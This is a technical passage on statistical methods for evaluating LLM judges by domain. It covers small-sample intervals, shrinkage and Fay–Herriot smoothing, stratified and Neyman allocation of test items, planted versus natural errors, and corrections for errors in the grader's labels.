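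Rates vary most in the smallest domains because the standard error falls as the number of items grows. Suppose ten of 20 domains have 10 items each, the other ten have 160 each, and the true rate is 80% in every domain. The small domains would typically score from 59% to 97%, and the large ones from 75% to 85%. Small domains would therefore take most of the places at the top and bottom of a ranking by score.

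Niche subjects often have the fewest items, so someone who looks only at the bottom of a ranking may conclude that the judge struggles with them, although the top of the same ranking would suggest that it does well on them. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cite earlier work on league tables of New York surgeons. Once statisticians allowed for uncertainty, the surgeons differed less than their ranks suggested.

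### Why the worst domain tends to improve

If all 20 domains have a true rate of 80%, the domain that scored 62% did so by chance. Its expected score on 20 new items is 80%, so it should improve by 18 points even though the judge hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The best domain should fall by about 15 points for the same reason.

Real differences between domains weaken the effect but don't remove it. If the true rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 7 points, a domain that scores 60% on 20 items has an expected true rate of about 72%, so its score should rise by about 12 points on new items. The discussion of shrinkage below explains the calculation.

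A developer who rewrites the prompt for the worst domain and tests it on new items will probably see the score rise even if the new prompt is no better. Running the old prompt on the same new items would show how much of the gain is due to the rewrite. Rerunning it on the original items wouldn't show this, because a model that answers consistently will repeat its low score, which will still understate how well it does on the domain as a whole.

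A test by Yin and colleagues shows this effect. Six small Qwen models, set up to use tools, answered eight questions in each of 20 subjects, and the researchers used the first four to predict accuracy on the last four. The subject's own score was a better predictor than the model's overall average for only two of the six models. The overall average missed by 17 to 24 points, depending on the model, but most of that error was unavoidable, because even someone who knew that a model's true rate was 80% would miss its score on four questions by 16 points on average.

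### Errors as the real sample

The true negative rate depends only on wrong answers. If a model answers 90% of a domain's 40 items correctly, it gets only four wrong, so the measured rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

If a judge has a 50% chance of catching each wrong answer, and each of 20 domains contains four wrong answers, there is a 72% chance that at least one domain shows a true negative rate of 100%, and the same chance that at least one shows 0%. A report could easily describe the judge as catching every mistake in geography and none in law, although it is equally good at both.

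The number of wrong answers also varies by chance. A domain of 40 items with an expected accuracy of 90% will contain no wrong answers about 1.5% of the time, which leaves the true negative rate undefined. In a test with 20 such domains, at least one will have no wrong answers about a quarter of the time.

As in the matched-answer test, strong models leave the fewest errors to study. LADDER's main question pool has 25 questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and GPT-5.5 answered 92.8% of them correctly. That leaves fewer than two wrong answers per subject on average, too few to show in which subjects the model notices its mistakes. When accuracy is low, right answers are scarce instead, which makes the true positive rate unreliable.

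### Intervals for small groups

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. With few items, the formula can give impossible results. For 18 right verdicts out of 20, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. For 20 out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and implies that the judge never errs.

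The Wilson interval avoids this by working in the other direction. It includes every possible true rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate instead of the observed one. If the true rate were 84%, for example, the standard error for 20 items would be 8.2 points. A score of 100% is 16 points higher, just within the limit, so the Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 starts at 84%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

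$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Agresti–Coull interval is a simpler alternative that adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the usual formula. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the results. The last column below uses a prior in which all rates are equally plausible.

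| Result | Usual formula | Agresti–Coull | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 68% to 98% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 81% to 103% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 1% to 99% | 15% to 85% | 15% to 85% | 15% to 85% |

The last row could represent a judge that catches two of the four wrong answers in a domain. That result is uninformative under any formula because it rests on only four answers.

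Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals for accuracy on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level at every size.

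Those figures average over all possible accuracies, and the usual formula does worst near 0 and 100%, where strong models often score. If the true rate is 95% and a domain has 20 items, the usual interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, mainly because 36% of such samples have no errors. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time, still slightly below the intended 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap, a popular alternative, performed poorly. It resamples the observed results many times and measures how much the average varies. If all 20 verdicts were right, every resample also contains 20 right verdicts, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.

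Bowyer and colleagues argue that each subtask needs an interval suited to its own size, because results from different subtasks don't come from the same distribution. They therefore reject using the size of the whole test to justify the usual formula, as some evaluators do. In the simulations, the standard correction for clusters of questions that share a reading passage also gave intervals that missed the true rate too often when there was little data.

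Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached a similar view of the bootstrap by simulating evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The simulations led to evalstats, a free software package that selects an interval and a significance test to suit the type and amount of data. Its defaults are set to give slightly more than 95% coverage, and it does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo chose that limit partly because, at around 15 items, it was hardest to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real effects. If the same limit applied to wrong answers, a domain with 90% accuracy would need about 150 items before evalstats reported a true negative rate.

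### Shrinkage

A better interval represents the uncertainty about a small domain's rate more accurately, but it adds no information about that rate. Shrinkage adds information from the other domains by assuming that the domains' rates are related. If most domains score near 80%, a domain that scores 60% on 20 items probably has a true rate above 60%.

The beta-binomial model makes this precise. It treats the results in each domain as independent trials with that domain's true rate, and assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. That distribution has a mean $\mu$ and a weight $m$, which says how many items' worth of evidence it supplies. For a domain with $x$ successes in $n$ items, the estimate is

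$$\frac{x + m\mu}{n + m}$$

Suppose a judge gets 12 of 20 verdicts right in one domain, the mean across domains is 0.8, and a prior centered on that mean counts as 30 items. The estimate is $(12 + 24)/(20 + 30) = 0.72$, with two fifths of the weight on the domain's own score of 60% and three fifths on the mean of 80%. The interval around this estimate runs from about 59% to 83%, which is narrower than the Wilson interval of 39% to 78% for the 20 items alone. If the domain had 200 items and the same score, its own data would get 87% of the weight and the estimate would be 63%.

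Researchers can estimate $m$ from how much the domain scores vary. Chance alone gives 20-item scores a standard deviation of 8.9 points. A prior worth 30 items corresponds to true rates with a standard deviation of 7 points, which would raise the standard deviation of the scores to about 11.4. But 20 domains with the same true rate would show a standard deviation of 11.4 or more about 4% of the time, so even 20 domains give only a rough idea of how much to shrink the scores. If the scores vary no more than they would by chance, the model shrinks them all to nearly the same value.

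A strong prior can also decide the result by itself. Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the beta-binomial model with two models on three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B's true accuracy is 2.5 points higher than model A's on the smallest task and equal on the others. The priors were worth about 4,000 questions per task, twenty times the weight of the data on the smallest task. They put A at 50% and B at 52.5%, so they favoured B before it had answered any questions. A bootstrap interval for A's average accuracy minus B's ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points, while the beta-binomial interval ran from −2.1 to −0.3, correctly favouring B. For their analysis of a real benchmark, Longjohn and colleagues used a much weaker prior that let the data determine the amount of shrinkage.

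### Using what is known about each domain

Shrinking every domain towards the same average is unfair to domains that differ for known reasons. The Fay–Herriot model, which survey statisticians developed for estimates about small areas or groups, shrinks each domain towards a prediction based on its characteristics, such as the average difficulty of its questions. If $z_i$ is the measured rate in domain $i$ and $d_i$ its sampling variance, the estimate is

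$$\gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,(\text{predicted rate}), \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much the true rates vary around their predictions. In the example above, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.005 and $d_i$ is 0.008, so $\gamma_i$ is 0.39. With a predicted rate of 80%, the model again gives 72%. If the domain has hard questions and the prediction is 65%, the estimate is 63%.

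The model treats $d_i$ as known, but researchers usually have to estimate it from the same few items. If all 20 verdicts in a domain are right, the usual formula gives an estimated variance of zero. Its $\gamma_i$ is then 1, so the model does not shrink the domain's perfect score, although a perfect score on 20 items needs shrinking. Estimating the variance from all domains together avoids this.

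Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine the Fay–Herriot model with cheap predictions for individual items. These might be an LLM judge's verdicts, or the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly. Suppose a domain has 200 answers, and people grade a random 20 of them and find 12 correct. A judge calls 75% of those 20 correct, but 85% of all 200. The graded answers were therefore probably worse than the rest, and the method adjusts for this:

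$$\text{adjusted rate} = 0.60 + \lambda\,(0.85 - 0.75)$$

The factor $\lambda$ comes from a regression of the human grades on the judge's verdicts across all domains. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the adjusted rate is 65%. If the verdicts are unrelated to the grades, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the judge has little effect on the adjusted rate. The Fay–Herriot model then shrinks the adjusted rate. When domains belong to larger categories, an extended version of the model can also use the other domains in the same category.

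Kawano and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark with an answer key and on real conversations that people had graded. They knew every outcome, so they could draw small samples and compare the estimates with the true rate in each domain. On both datasets, smoothing gave more accurate estimates and better intervals than using each domain's data alone, and the intervals' coverage was close to the stated level.

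The adjustment helps only as much as the judge's verdicts correlate with the human grades. Arawjo builds a similar correction into evalstats and suggests using a judge only if the square of its correlation with human graders is at least 0.4. At exactly 0.4, with many ungraded answers, the standard error falls by about 23%, as if people had graded 33 answers instead of 20. The correction is still needed when agreement is high, because with enough scores, a small but consistent bias in the judge's scores can look like a real difference between groups.

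Smoothing also can't repair a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues simulated a study of user satisfaction in 63 domains, where responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as other responses. Collecting more data did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true rates far less often than they should have. The same could happen if developers graded mostly answers that users had complained about.

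### Intervals that miss unusual domains

Intervals with 95% coverage across all domains can have higher or lower coverage in a single domain. Lei and Si (2025), in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, explain that Bayesian intervals with shrinkage contain the true rate too often for domains near the prior mean and too rarely for domains far from it.

With a prior that has a mean of 0.8 and a weight of 30 items, and with 20 items per domain, the 95% interval contains the true rate more than 99% of the time if that rate is 80%, but only about 75% of the time if it is 65%. The Wilson interval contains a true rate of 65% about 97% of the time. A domain at 65% is about two standard deviations below the prior mean, so a set of 20 domains could easily include one. The judge would be least reliable in that domain, and shrinkage would make the judge look better there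 than it is.

Lei and Si calculated coverage for a prior centred on 50%. Averaged evenly over all true rates from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 81% of the time with 5 observations per domain and 88% with 50. These averages exaggerate the problem for domains that resemble the prior, because they give extreme rates, which are unlikely under the prior, the same weight as central ones. If the true rates followed the prior, average coverage would be 95%. The objection matters most to someone interested in one particular domain.

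To fix this, they propose an interval called FAB, short for "frequentist, assisted by Bayes". An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. FAB keeps the total at 5% for every possible true rate but splits it unequally between the two sides. It uses the prior to choose the split that should give the shortest intervals on average. Intervals are shorter for domains near the prior mean and longer for unusual domains. Because the prior affects only the split, a wrong prior makes a FAB interval longer but doesn't make it miss the true rate more often, as it can with an ordinary Bayesian interval.

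This guarantee is exact for normally distributed data. Lei and Si adapted the method to proportions, where it is approximate, and found that their intervals had better coverage than ordinary Bayesian ones but were wider. A shrunken estimate is therefore good for ranking many domains or predicting their future scores, but a Wilson or FAB interval is safer for a claim about a single domain.

### Self-assessment by subject in LADDER

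In LADDER's main experiment, each model answered up to 50 questions in each of 50 sessions, and simulated users reacted to the answers. The model then estimated its accuracy in each subject, with or without seeing the session's history. Yin and colleagues compared these estimates with the accuracy observed in that session for every subject with at least two answers.

A session has an average of only 2.5 answers per subject, so the observed accuracies are very noisy. After an adjustment for general overconfidence or underconfidence, GPT-5.5's estimates without the history differed from the observed accuracies by an average of 10.6 points. But if its true accuracy were 92.8% in every subject and it gave that figure as its estimate each time, the average difference would still be about 11 or 12 points. The 10.6-point error therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 misjudges its strengths.

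Combining the 50 sessions reduced the error to 4.2 points. The combined sessions contain about 125 answers per subject, but only 25 different questions, each asked about five times. If GPT-5.5 answers a repeated question the same way each time, even a perfect estimate of its general accuracy in a subject would miss by about 4 points. Giving every subject the same estimate would have missed by only 5.1 points. Because GPT-5.5 gets so few questions wrong, a model with perfect knowledge of its strengths would score only slightly better on this test than one with none.

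The results for weaker models are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B was right 61% of the time, and chance would account for an error of about 8 points. Its estimates were off by 13.4 points, slightly more than the 12.9 points for a single estimate applied to all subjects. Its accuracy seems to differ between subjects, but its estimates don't track the differences. For 12 of the 18 models, a single estimate was closer than the model's own pattern of estimates.

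LADDER's scoring also penalizes shrinkage. The benchmark treats the observed accuracy as the truth, so counting the right answers in a session gets a perfect score, and any move from that count towards the average lowers the score. With two answers per subject, however, the count is a poor guide to how the model would do on other questions, and moving it towards the average would usually improve it.

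One of the benchmark's methods shrinks each subject's estimated accuracy towards 50% by adding one right and one wrong answer to the subject's counts. With complete and correct feedback, its estimates missed Qwen2.5-7B's session accuracies by 10.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 17.2. For GPT-5.5, using one overall average for all subjects missed by only 11.5 points. Shrinking towards 50% makes little sense for a model that is right 93% of the time, since a subject with two right answers out of two gets an estimate of 75%.

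### Domain totals in ConfabQA

Totals for large domains can also be misleading if they mix different kinds of questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduced ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions in four domains. Each domain covers well-known and obscure facts from before the models' training-data cut-off, and facts from after it. The 12 combinations of domain and fact type each contain between 33 and 127 questions. The table shows how often the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly. The last column gives equal weight to the group of questions from before the cut-off and the group from after it.

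| Domain | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off | All questions | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 25 of 87 (28.7%) | 50 of 119 (42.0%) | 36.4% | 35.4% |
| Culture | 42 of 68 (61.8%) | 23 of 121 (19.0%) | 34.4% | 40.4% |
| History | 54 of 70 (77.1%) | 13 of 127 (10.2%) | 34.0% | 43.7% |
| Cinema | 19 of 71 (26.8%) | 9 of 121 (7.4%) | 14.6% | 17.1% |

Science has the highest total, but it ranks third when the two periods count equally. It leads history only if more than about 60% of the questions concern events after the cut-off, and in ConfabQA 62% do. Kazei included many such questions to make the model refuse to answer, so the total reflects the design of the test more than what the model knows.

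Sampling error alone makes the order of the top three domains doubtful. Science leads history by 2.4 points overall, and the standard error of that difference is 4.8 points. Cinema is more than four standard errors below history, so its last place is much more secure. History is 48 points ahead of science before the cut-off and 32 points behind it afterwards, and both differences are far too large to be chance.

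Kazei attributes the model's surprisingly good results on recent science to a handful of questions about Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. That is too few to explain the results, because the model's accuracy would fall to its level on the older science questions only if it had 16 fewer right answers. Many questions follow shared templates, so groups of them may be easy or hard together. The standard errors would then understate the real uncertainty.

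ConfabQA measures accuracy, but a study of self-judgment that used the same questions would have even less data for some rates. The true positive rate for recent cinema questions would depend on nine right answers, and the true negative rate for older history questions on 16 wrong ones.

An earlier version had a fifth domain, sports, in which Qwen3-1.7B answered none of 26 questions correctly. Kazei dropped it because the study needed right answers to compare with wrong ones. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 26 runs from 0 to 13%, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. Dropping the domain was reasonable, but it makes the model look more accurate. If sports had been as large as the other domains and the model had still answered every question wrong, overall accuracy would have been about 24% instead of 30%.

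## Building a balanced and stratified evaluation set

ConfabQA's domain totals depended on how many recent questions each domain contained, and some of its groups had too few wrong answers to study. Researchers building a new test set can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how many items to draw from each group, or stratum.

The example design tests whether a judge can tell if its own answers are right. It crosses two task types, two label orders, right and wrong answers, and five domains, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 cells.

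### Assigned and sampled variables

| Variable | Values | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Multiple choice, short answer | The researcher, who writes every question both ways |
| Label order | "Correct" listed first, "incorrect" listed first | The researcher, who shows every answer to the judge twice |
| Domain | Five subjects | The researcher, when choosing questions |
| Correctness | Right, wrong | The model, when it answers |

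Because the judge sees every answer in both label orders, the 40 cells need only 20 sets of answers.

Correctness is harder to control because researchers can't assign genuine mistakes to a model. They have to collect the mistakes it makes, and it makes more of them on hard questions. The cells for wrong answers will therefore contain harder questions, on average, than the cells for right answers, even if all the cells are the same size.

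Sorting answers by correctness also confounds the comparison between formats, because the model may get different sets of questions wrong in each one. For example, it might get 10% of the questions wrong in multiple choice and 25% wrong in short answer. The additional short-answer errors would probably be on easier questions, where the judge may be better at spotting mistakes. Comparing only the questions that the model got wrong in both formats removes this difference but leaves fewer items.

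### Filling the cells for wrong answers

Suppose the researcher wants 50 answers in each of the 20 sets. For each domain and format, the procedure is:

1. Draw questions at random from a large pool and have the model answer them.
2. Grade each answer, and continue until 50 are wrong.
3. Choose 50 of the right answers at random.
4. Record how many answers it took.

Collecting 50 errors takes an average of 200 answers if the model errs 25% of the time, 500 at 10% and 2,500 at 2%. The number of answers sampled also gives an estimate of the base rate of errors. If the fiftieth error comes with the 500th answer, the estimated rate is 49/499, or 9.8%. Dividing 50 by 500 would slightly overestimate the rate, because this kind of sampling always stops on an error.

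Large question pools can supply many natural mistakes. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from Qwen3-8B to 136,515 questions on general knowledge and mathematics. A grading model marked 21% of the answers wrong, or nearly 29,000. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, it marked 14% of about 97,000 answers wrong. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so filling their cells would take more questions.

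Using a weaker model is a quicker way to balance right and wrong answers. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues obtained a more balanced set from Qwen3-1.7B. But in a study of self-judgment, the weaker model must also judge the answers, so the results would describe that model and not the stronger one.

The changed balance can also affect scores by itself. The study used a small text classifier trained to predict from the question alone whether each Qwen model would answer correctly. The classifier's AUC was almost the same for both models, 75.8 and 75.7. Its PR-AUC, which averages the precision of its failure predictions over thresholds, rose from 45.5 for the larger model to 64.7 for the smaller one. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of failures, so most of the rise probably came from the smaller model failing more often.

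### Dividing a fixed number of judgments

Once someone has graded the model's answers, the researcher must decide how many with each grade to show the judge. The best mix depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

The judge in the arithmetic and history example labels 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers "correct". When 90% of the answers are right, it labels 91.5% of all answers "correct". To estimate that overall rate, proportional sampling takes 90% of the judgments from right answers and 10% from wrong ones, matching their shares of all answers.

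Neyman allocation also considers how much the verdicts vary within each stratum. If $W_h$ is a stratum's share of all answers and $S_h$ the standard deviation of the verdicts in it, the sample sizes $n_h$ follow the rule

$$n_h \propto W_h S_h, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{a_h(1-a_h)}$$

where $a_h$ is the share that the judge accepts. Here $S_h$ is 0.218 for right answers and 0.490 for wrong ones. Multiplying by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.196 and 0.049, a division of 80/20. Wrong answers get twice their natural share because the judge's verdicts on them vary more.

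The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 judgments, after weighting the results back to the natural mix where necessary.

| Right/wrong | Share called "correct" | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 (proportional) | 0.82 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 80/20 (Neyman) | 0.78 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 50/50 (equal cells) | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall share, but only by a tiny margin. Although equal cells are slightly less precise for the overall share, they more than halve the standard error of the true negative rate compared with proportional sampling. They are therefore the better default for studying whether a judge detects its own mistakes.

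*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both proportional and Neyman allocation by minimising a sum of terms $c_h/n_h$ for a fixed total sample. The solution is $n_h \propto \sqrt{c_h}$. Setting $c_h = W_h^2 S_h^2$ minimises the variance and gives Neyman allocation. Setting $c_h = W_h^2$ minimises an upper bound on the error that holds however the verdicts vary, and gives proportional allocation. For balanced accuracy, $c_h = S_h^2/4$, and the best division is 31% right answers and 69% wrong ones. An even split is only slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.20 points instead of 1.12.

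Neyman allocation needs the values of $S_h$, which researchers don't know before the test and can estimate poorly from a small pilot. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, it has a 60% chance of accepting all ten in a pilot of ten right answers. The estimated $S_h$ is then zero, and the rule would assign no further judgments to right answers, although they make up 90% of the total. *TS-Neyman* (2026) reduces this risk by choosing the stratum for each new observation in turn. It draws a plausible variance for every stratum based on the data so far and samples where the next observation would help most, so it continues to explore strata whose variance is uncertain.

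These calculations are based on a limited number of judgments. Collecting 500 wrong answers at a 10% error rate means generating and grading about 5,000 answers, and if judging takes little compute, the judge might as well evaluate them all. Discarding surplus right answers makes sense mainly when each judgment involves long reasoning or when the judge must evaluate every answer under many prompts.

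### When grading is the expensive part

Researchers cannot stratify answers by correctness until the answers are graded. If experts must do the grading, researchers have to choose which answers to send them based on information that is easier to get than expert grades.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer every question ten times and sorted the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They then graded the larger model's answers to a sample from each stratum. They chose the sample sizes with a rule similar to Neyman allocation, using the variation in the smaller model's answers in place of the unknown $S_h$.

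The table shows the average squared error on a corrected version of MMLU, as a percentage of the error from simple random sampling.

| Allocation | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true $S_h$ | 82.8% |

The approximate method came close to the best possible result even though a constant in its formula prevents any stratum from being sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. Differences of a few points at a single sample size are unreliable. With 100 graded answers, for instance, the approximate method appeared to beat the theoretical optimum by five points, which can only reflect chance or rounding.

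Across four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' method needed between 15% and 28% fewer graded answers than simple random sampling to estimate overall accuracy with the same precision. It samples questions with uncertain outcomes more often, so it will tend to collect more wrong answers, but it does not guarantee enough of them in each domain.

### Weighting back to the mix met in use

In a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the judge calls 77.5% of answers "correct". To recover the 91.5% it would accept in use, the researcher weights each stratum's rate by its share in use:

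$$\text{share called "correct"} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat a_h = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60$$

In the 40-cell design, each $W_h$ is the share of real answers with a particular domain, format and correctness. Label order is an artificial variable, so the researcher averages over it.

Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting gives an unbiased estimate for the question pool under any allocation, as long as every stratum supplies at least one item and sampling within strata is random. The pool must still resemble real use, or the weights must come from a graded sample of real answers. For this judge, assuming a base rate of 85% instead of 90% changes the estimated share called "correct" by only 1.75 points.

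Weighting matters more for other figures, such as the share of answers the judge labels "correct" that are actually wrong. This share is 39% in the balanced sample but would be only 6.6% in use, so reporting the unweighted figure would overstate it nearly sixfold. The true positive and true negative rates don't need weighting for correctness, but they may still need it for domain and format.

### Planted and borrowed errors

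When natural mistakes are scarce, researchers can ask a model to insert errors into right answers, or use wrong answers from other models. Both methods confound correctness with authorship if all the right answers are the judge's own.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of its own answers and 60% of other models' answers, whether they are right or wrong. If every right answer in the evaluation set is its own and every wrong answer comes from another model, its true positive rate is 90% and its true negative rate is 40%. Its balanced accuracy is then 65%, above the 50% expected from chance, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

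Planted errors may also be easier to find. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or select from their outputs. In its factual section, the reward model must pick the one accurate answer out of four. The researchers took some inaccurate answers from models' ordinary replies and got others by instructing models to make subtle factual errors. Items were hardest when all the inaccurate answers were ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes alone supplied too few items, so the final section combines 213 of them with 269 that use instructed errors.

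Malik and colleagues infer that reward models are good at spotting induced errors. But the questions may explain part of the difference between induced and natural errors. An item with three natural mistakes needs a question that models often get wrong, whereas a model can insert errors into an answer to any question. Comparing both kinds of error on the same questions would settle whether the choice of questions matters.

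In the same section, taking all four answers from one model or mixing several models made no clear difference to difficulty. But in a separate experiment with 977 prompts, reward models slightly favoured answers from the model they were built on. Authorship is therefore still worth controlling, especially when the judge wrote some of the answers.

If planted errors are unavoidable, the set should also include right answers that the model used to plant them has rewritten without changing their correctness, so that signs of rewriting don't reveal which answers are wrong. Similarly, if the set includes borrowed wrong answers, it should include right answers borrowed from the same source. Reporting the true negative rate separately for natural and planted errors shows whether the planted ones were easier to detect.

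### Choosing only hard questions

Another shortcut is to use only questions that the model often gets wrong. In the example below, 80% of a domain's questions are easy and 20% are hard.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 97% | 82% | 95% |
| True negative rate | 80% | 30% | 40% |

A researcher who uses only hard questions needs about 250 answers to find 100 errors, compared with 1,000 for a random sample. But both of the judge's rates are lower on this sample than they would be in use. Weighting by correctness can't fix this, because the sample contains no answers to easy questions.

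A researcher can avoid the bias by sampling more hard questions while keeping some easy ones. With 250 of each, the researcher would find about 106 wrong answers and give each answer to an easy question four times the weight of an answer to a hard one. The standard error of the true negative rate would be 5.8 points, compared with 6.9 for 500 random questions. The gain is smaller than one would expect from the number of errors, because the roughly six errors on easy questions carry a fifth of the wrong answers' total weight.

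### Errors in the correctness labels

Short answers often need a grader that can recognise different wordings, usually another language model. Researchers usually call a grader's true positive rate its sensitivity and its true negative rate its specificity.

Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. It marks 85 of the wrong answers wrong, but also 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 130 answers marked wrong, 35% are therefore right. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the grader's mistakes, it accepts

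$$\frac{0.95\times 45 + 0.60\times 85}{130} = 72\%$$

of the answers marked wrong, although it accepts only 60% of those that are wrong. Its measured true positive rate hardly changes, falling from 95% to 94.4%.

Balancing the set does not reduce this problem, because a cell of 50 answers marked wrong would still contain about 17 right ones. The problem is worse for more accurate models. If 98% of the answers were right, 74% of those marked wrong would be right, and the judge would appear to accept 86% of wrong answers. A developer could conclude that judges become more lenient as models improve, even though neither the judge nor the grader has changed.

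Grader error can also make answer format appear to affect the judge when it doesn't. A program can check multiple-choice answers without error by comparing letters. If the short answers went through the grader above, the judge would appear to accept 60% of wrong multiple-choice answers and 72% of wrong short answers, even if it treated both formats alike.

One remedy is to keep only answers on which two graders agree. If two graders of this quality make independent errors, only 3% of the answers that both mark wrong would be right. Agreement removes fewer errors if the graders share misconceptions, as language models often do. The researcher would also discard 111 answers, including about a quarter of all the wrong ones, and those are probably the hardest to recognise. Malik and colleagues discarded around 30% of their factual items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed.

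### Correcting for grader error

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests, uses the grader's known error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. If the grader marks a share $\hat p$ of answers right, and its sensitivity and specificity are $q_1$ and $q_0$, the corrected share is

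$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, the grader marks 87% as right, so the formula gives (0.87 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.90, the true base rate.

The researcher can correct the judge's true negative rate by applying the formula separately to the answers the judge accepted and those it rejected. The counts are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| Judge's verdict | Marked right | Marked wrong | Right after correction | Wrong after correction |
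|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 821.25 | 93.75 | 855 | 60 |
| "Incorrect" | 48.75 | 36.25 | 45 | 40 |

The judge therefore accepted 60 of 100 wrong answers, as it should have in this example.

The correction treats human labels as the truth and estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a set of answers that both people and the grader have marked. It still works if the base rate in that set differs from the one in the test, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is useful when the set is balanced. A common alternative adds the average difference between human and grader marks to the grader's result. With a balanced set, that method would estimate the base rate in the example at 82% instead of 90%.

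However, a grader's error rates often vary with the model and subject being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the divisor in the formula, for graders marking MMLU-Pro answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, the divisor was 0.40 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5 7B in mathematics, and 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Using the same error rates for both models could even make the estimated difference in accuracy clearly negative when the real difference was positive.

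A 40-cell study should therefore check the grader separately in each domain and format. Lee and colleagues' conference poster describes a suitable version of the correction, which estimates the grader's error rates in each stratum, corrects each stratum's score and then averages the scores.

Correcting the judge's rates also requires that, among answers of the same correctness, the grader's mistakes be unrelated to the judge's verdicts. Two language models may well miss the same errors. If the judge accepted 60 wrong answers, including all 15 that the grader missed, the correction would give 52.5% instead of 60%. Stratifying by the judge's verdict as well would solve this but require more human labels.

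Those labels also limit precision. With 1,000 graded answers and human checks on 100 right and 100 wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected base rate is 2.8 points, compared with 0.9 if the grader's marks were perfect. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot to decide how to divide the human checks. For this grader, their rule assigns about 160 of the 200 checks to right answers, which reduces the standard error to 2.5 points. Right answers need more checks because there are so many of them that even a small error rate puts many in the wrong group.

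Sometimes it is better to use the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two replies, and none gave a more precise corrected estimate than the same number of human labels alone. For the grader in the example, the correction would reduce the variance of the estimated base rate by only about 4%, even with unlimited graded answers.

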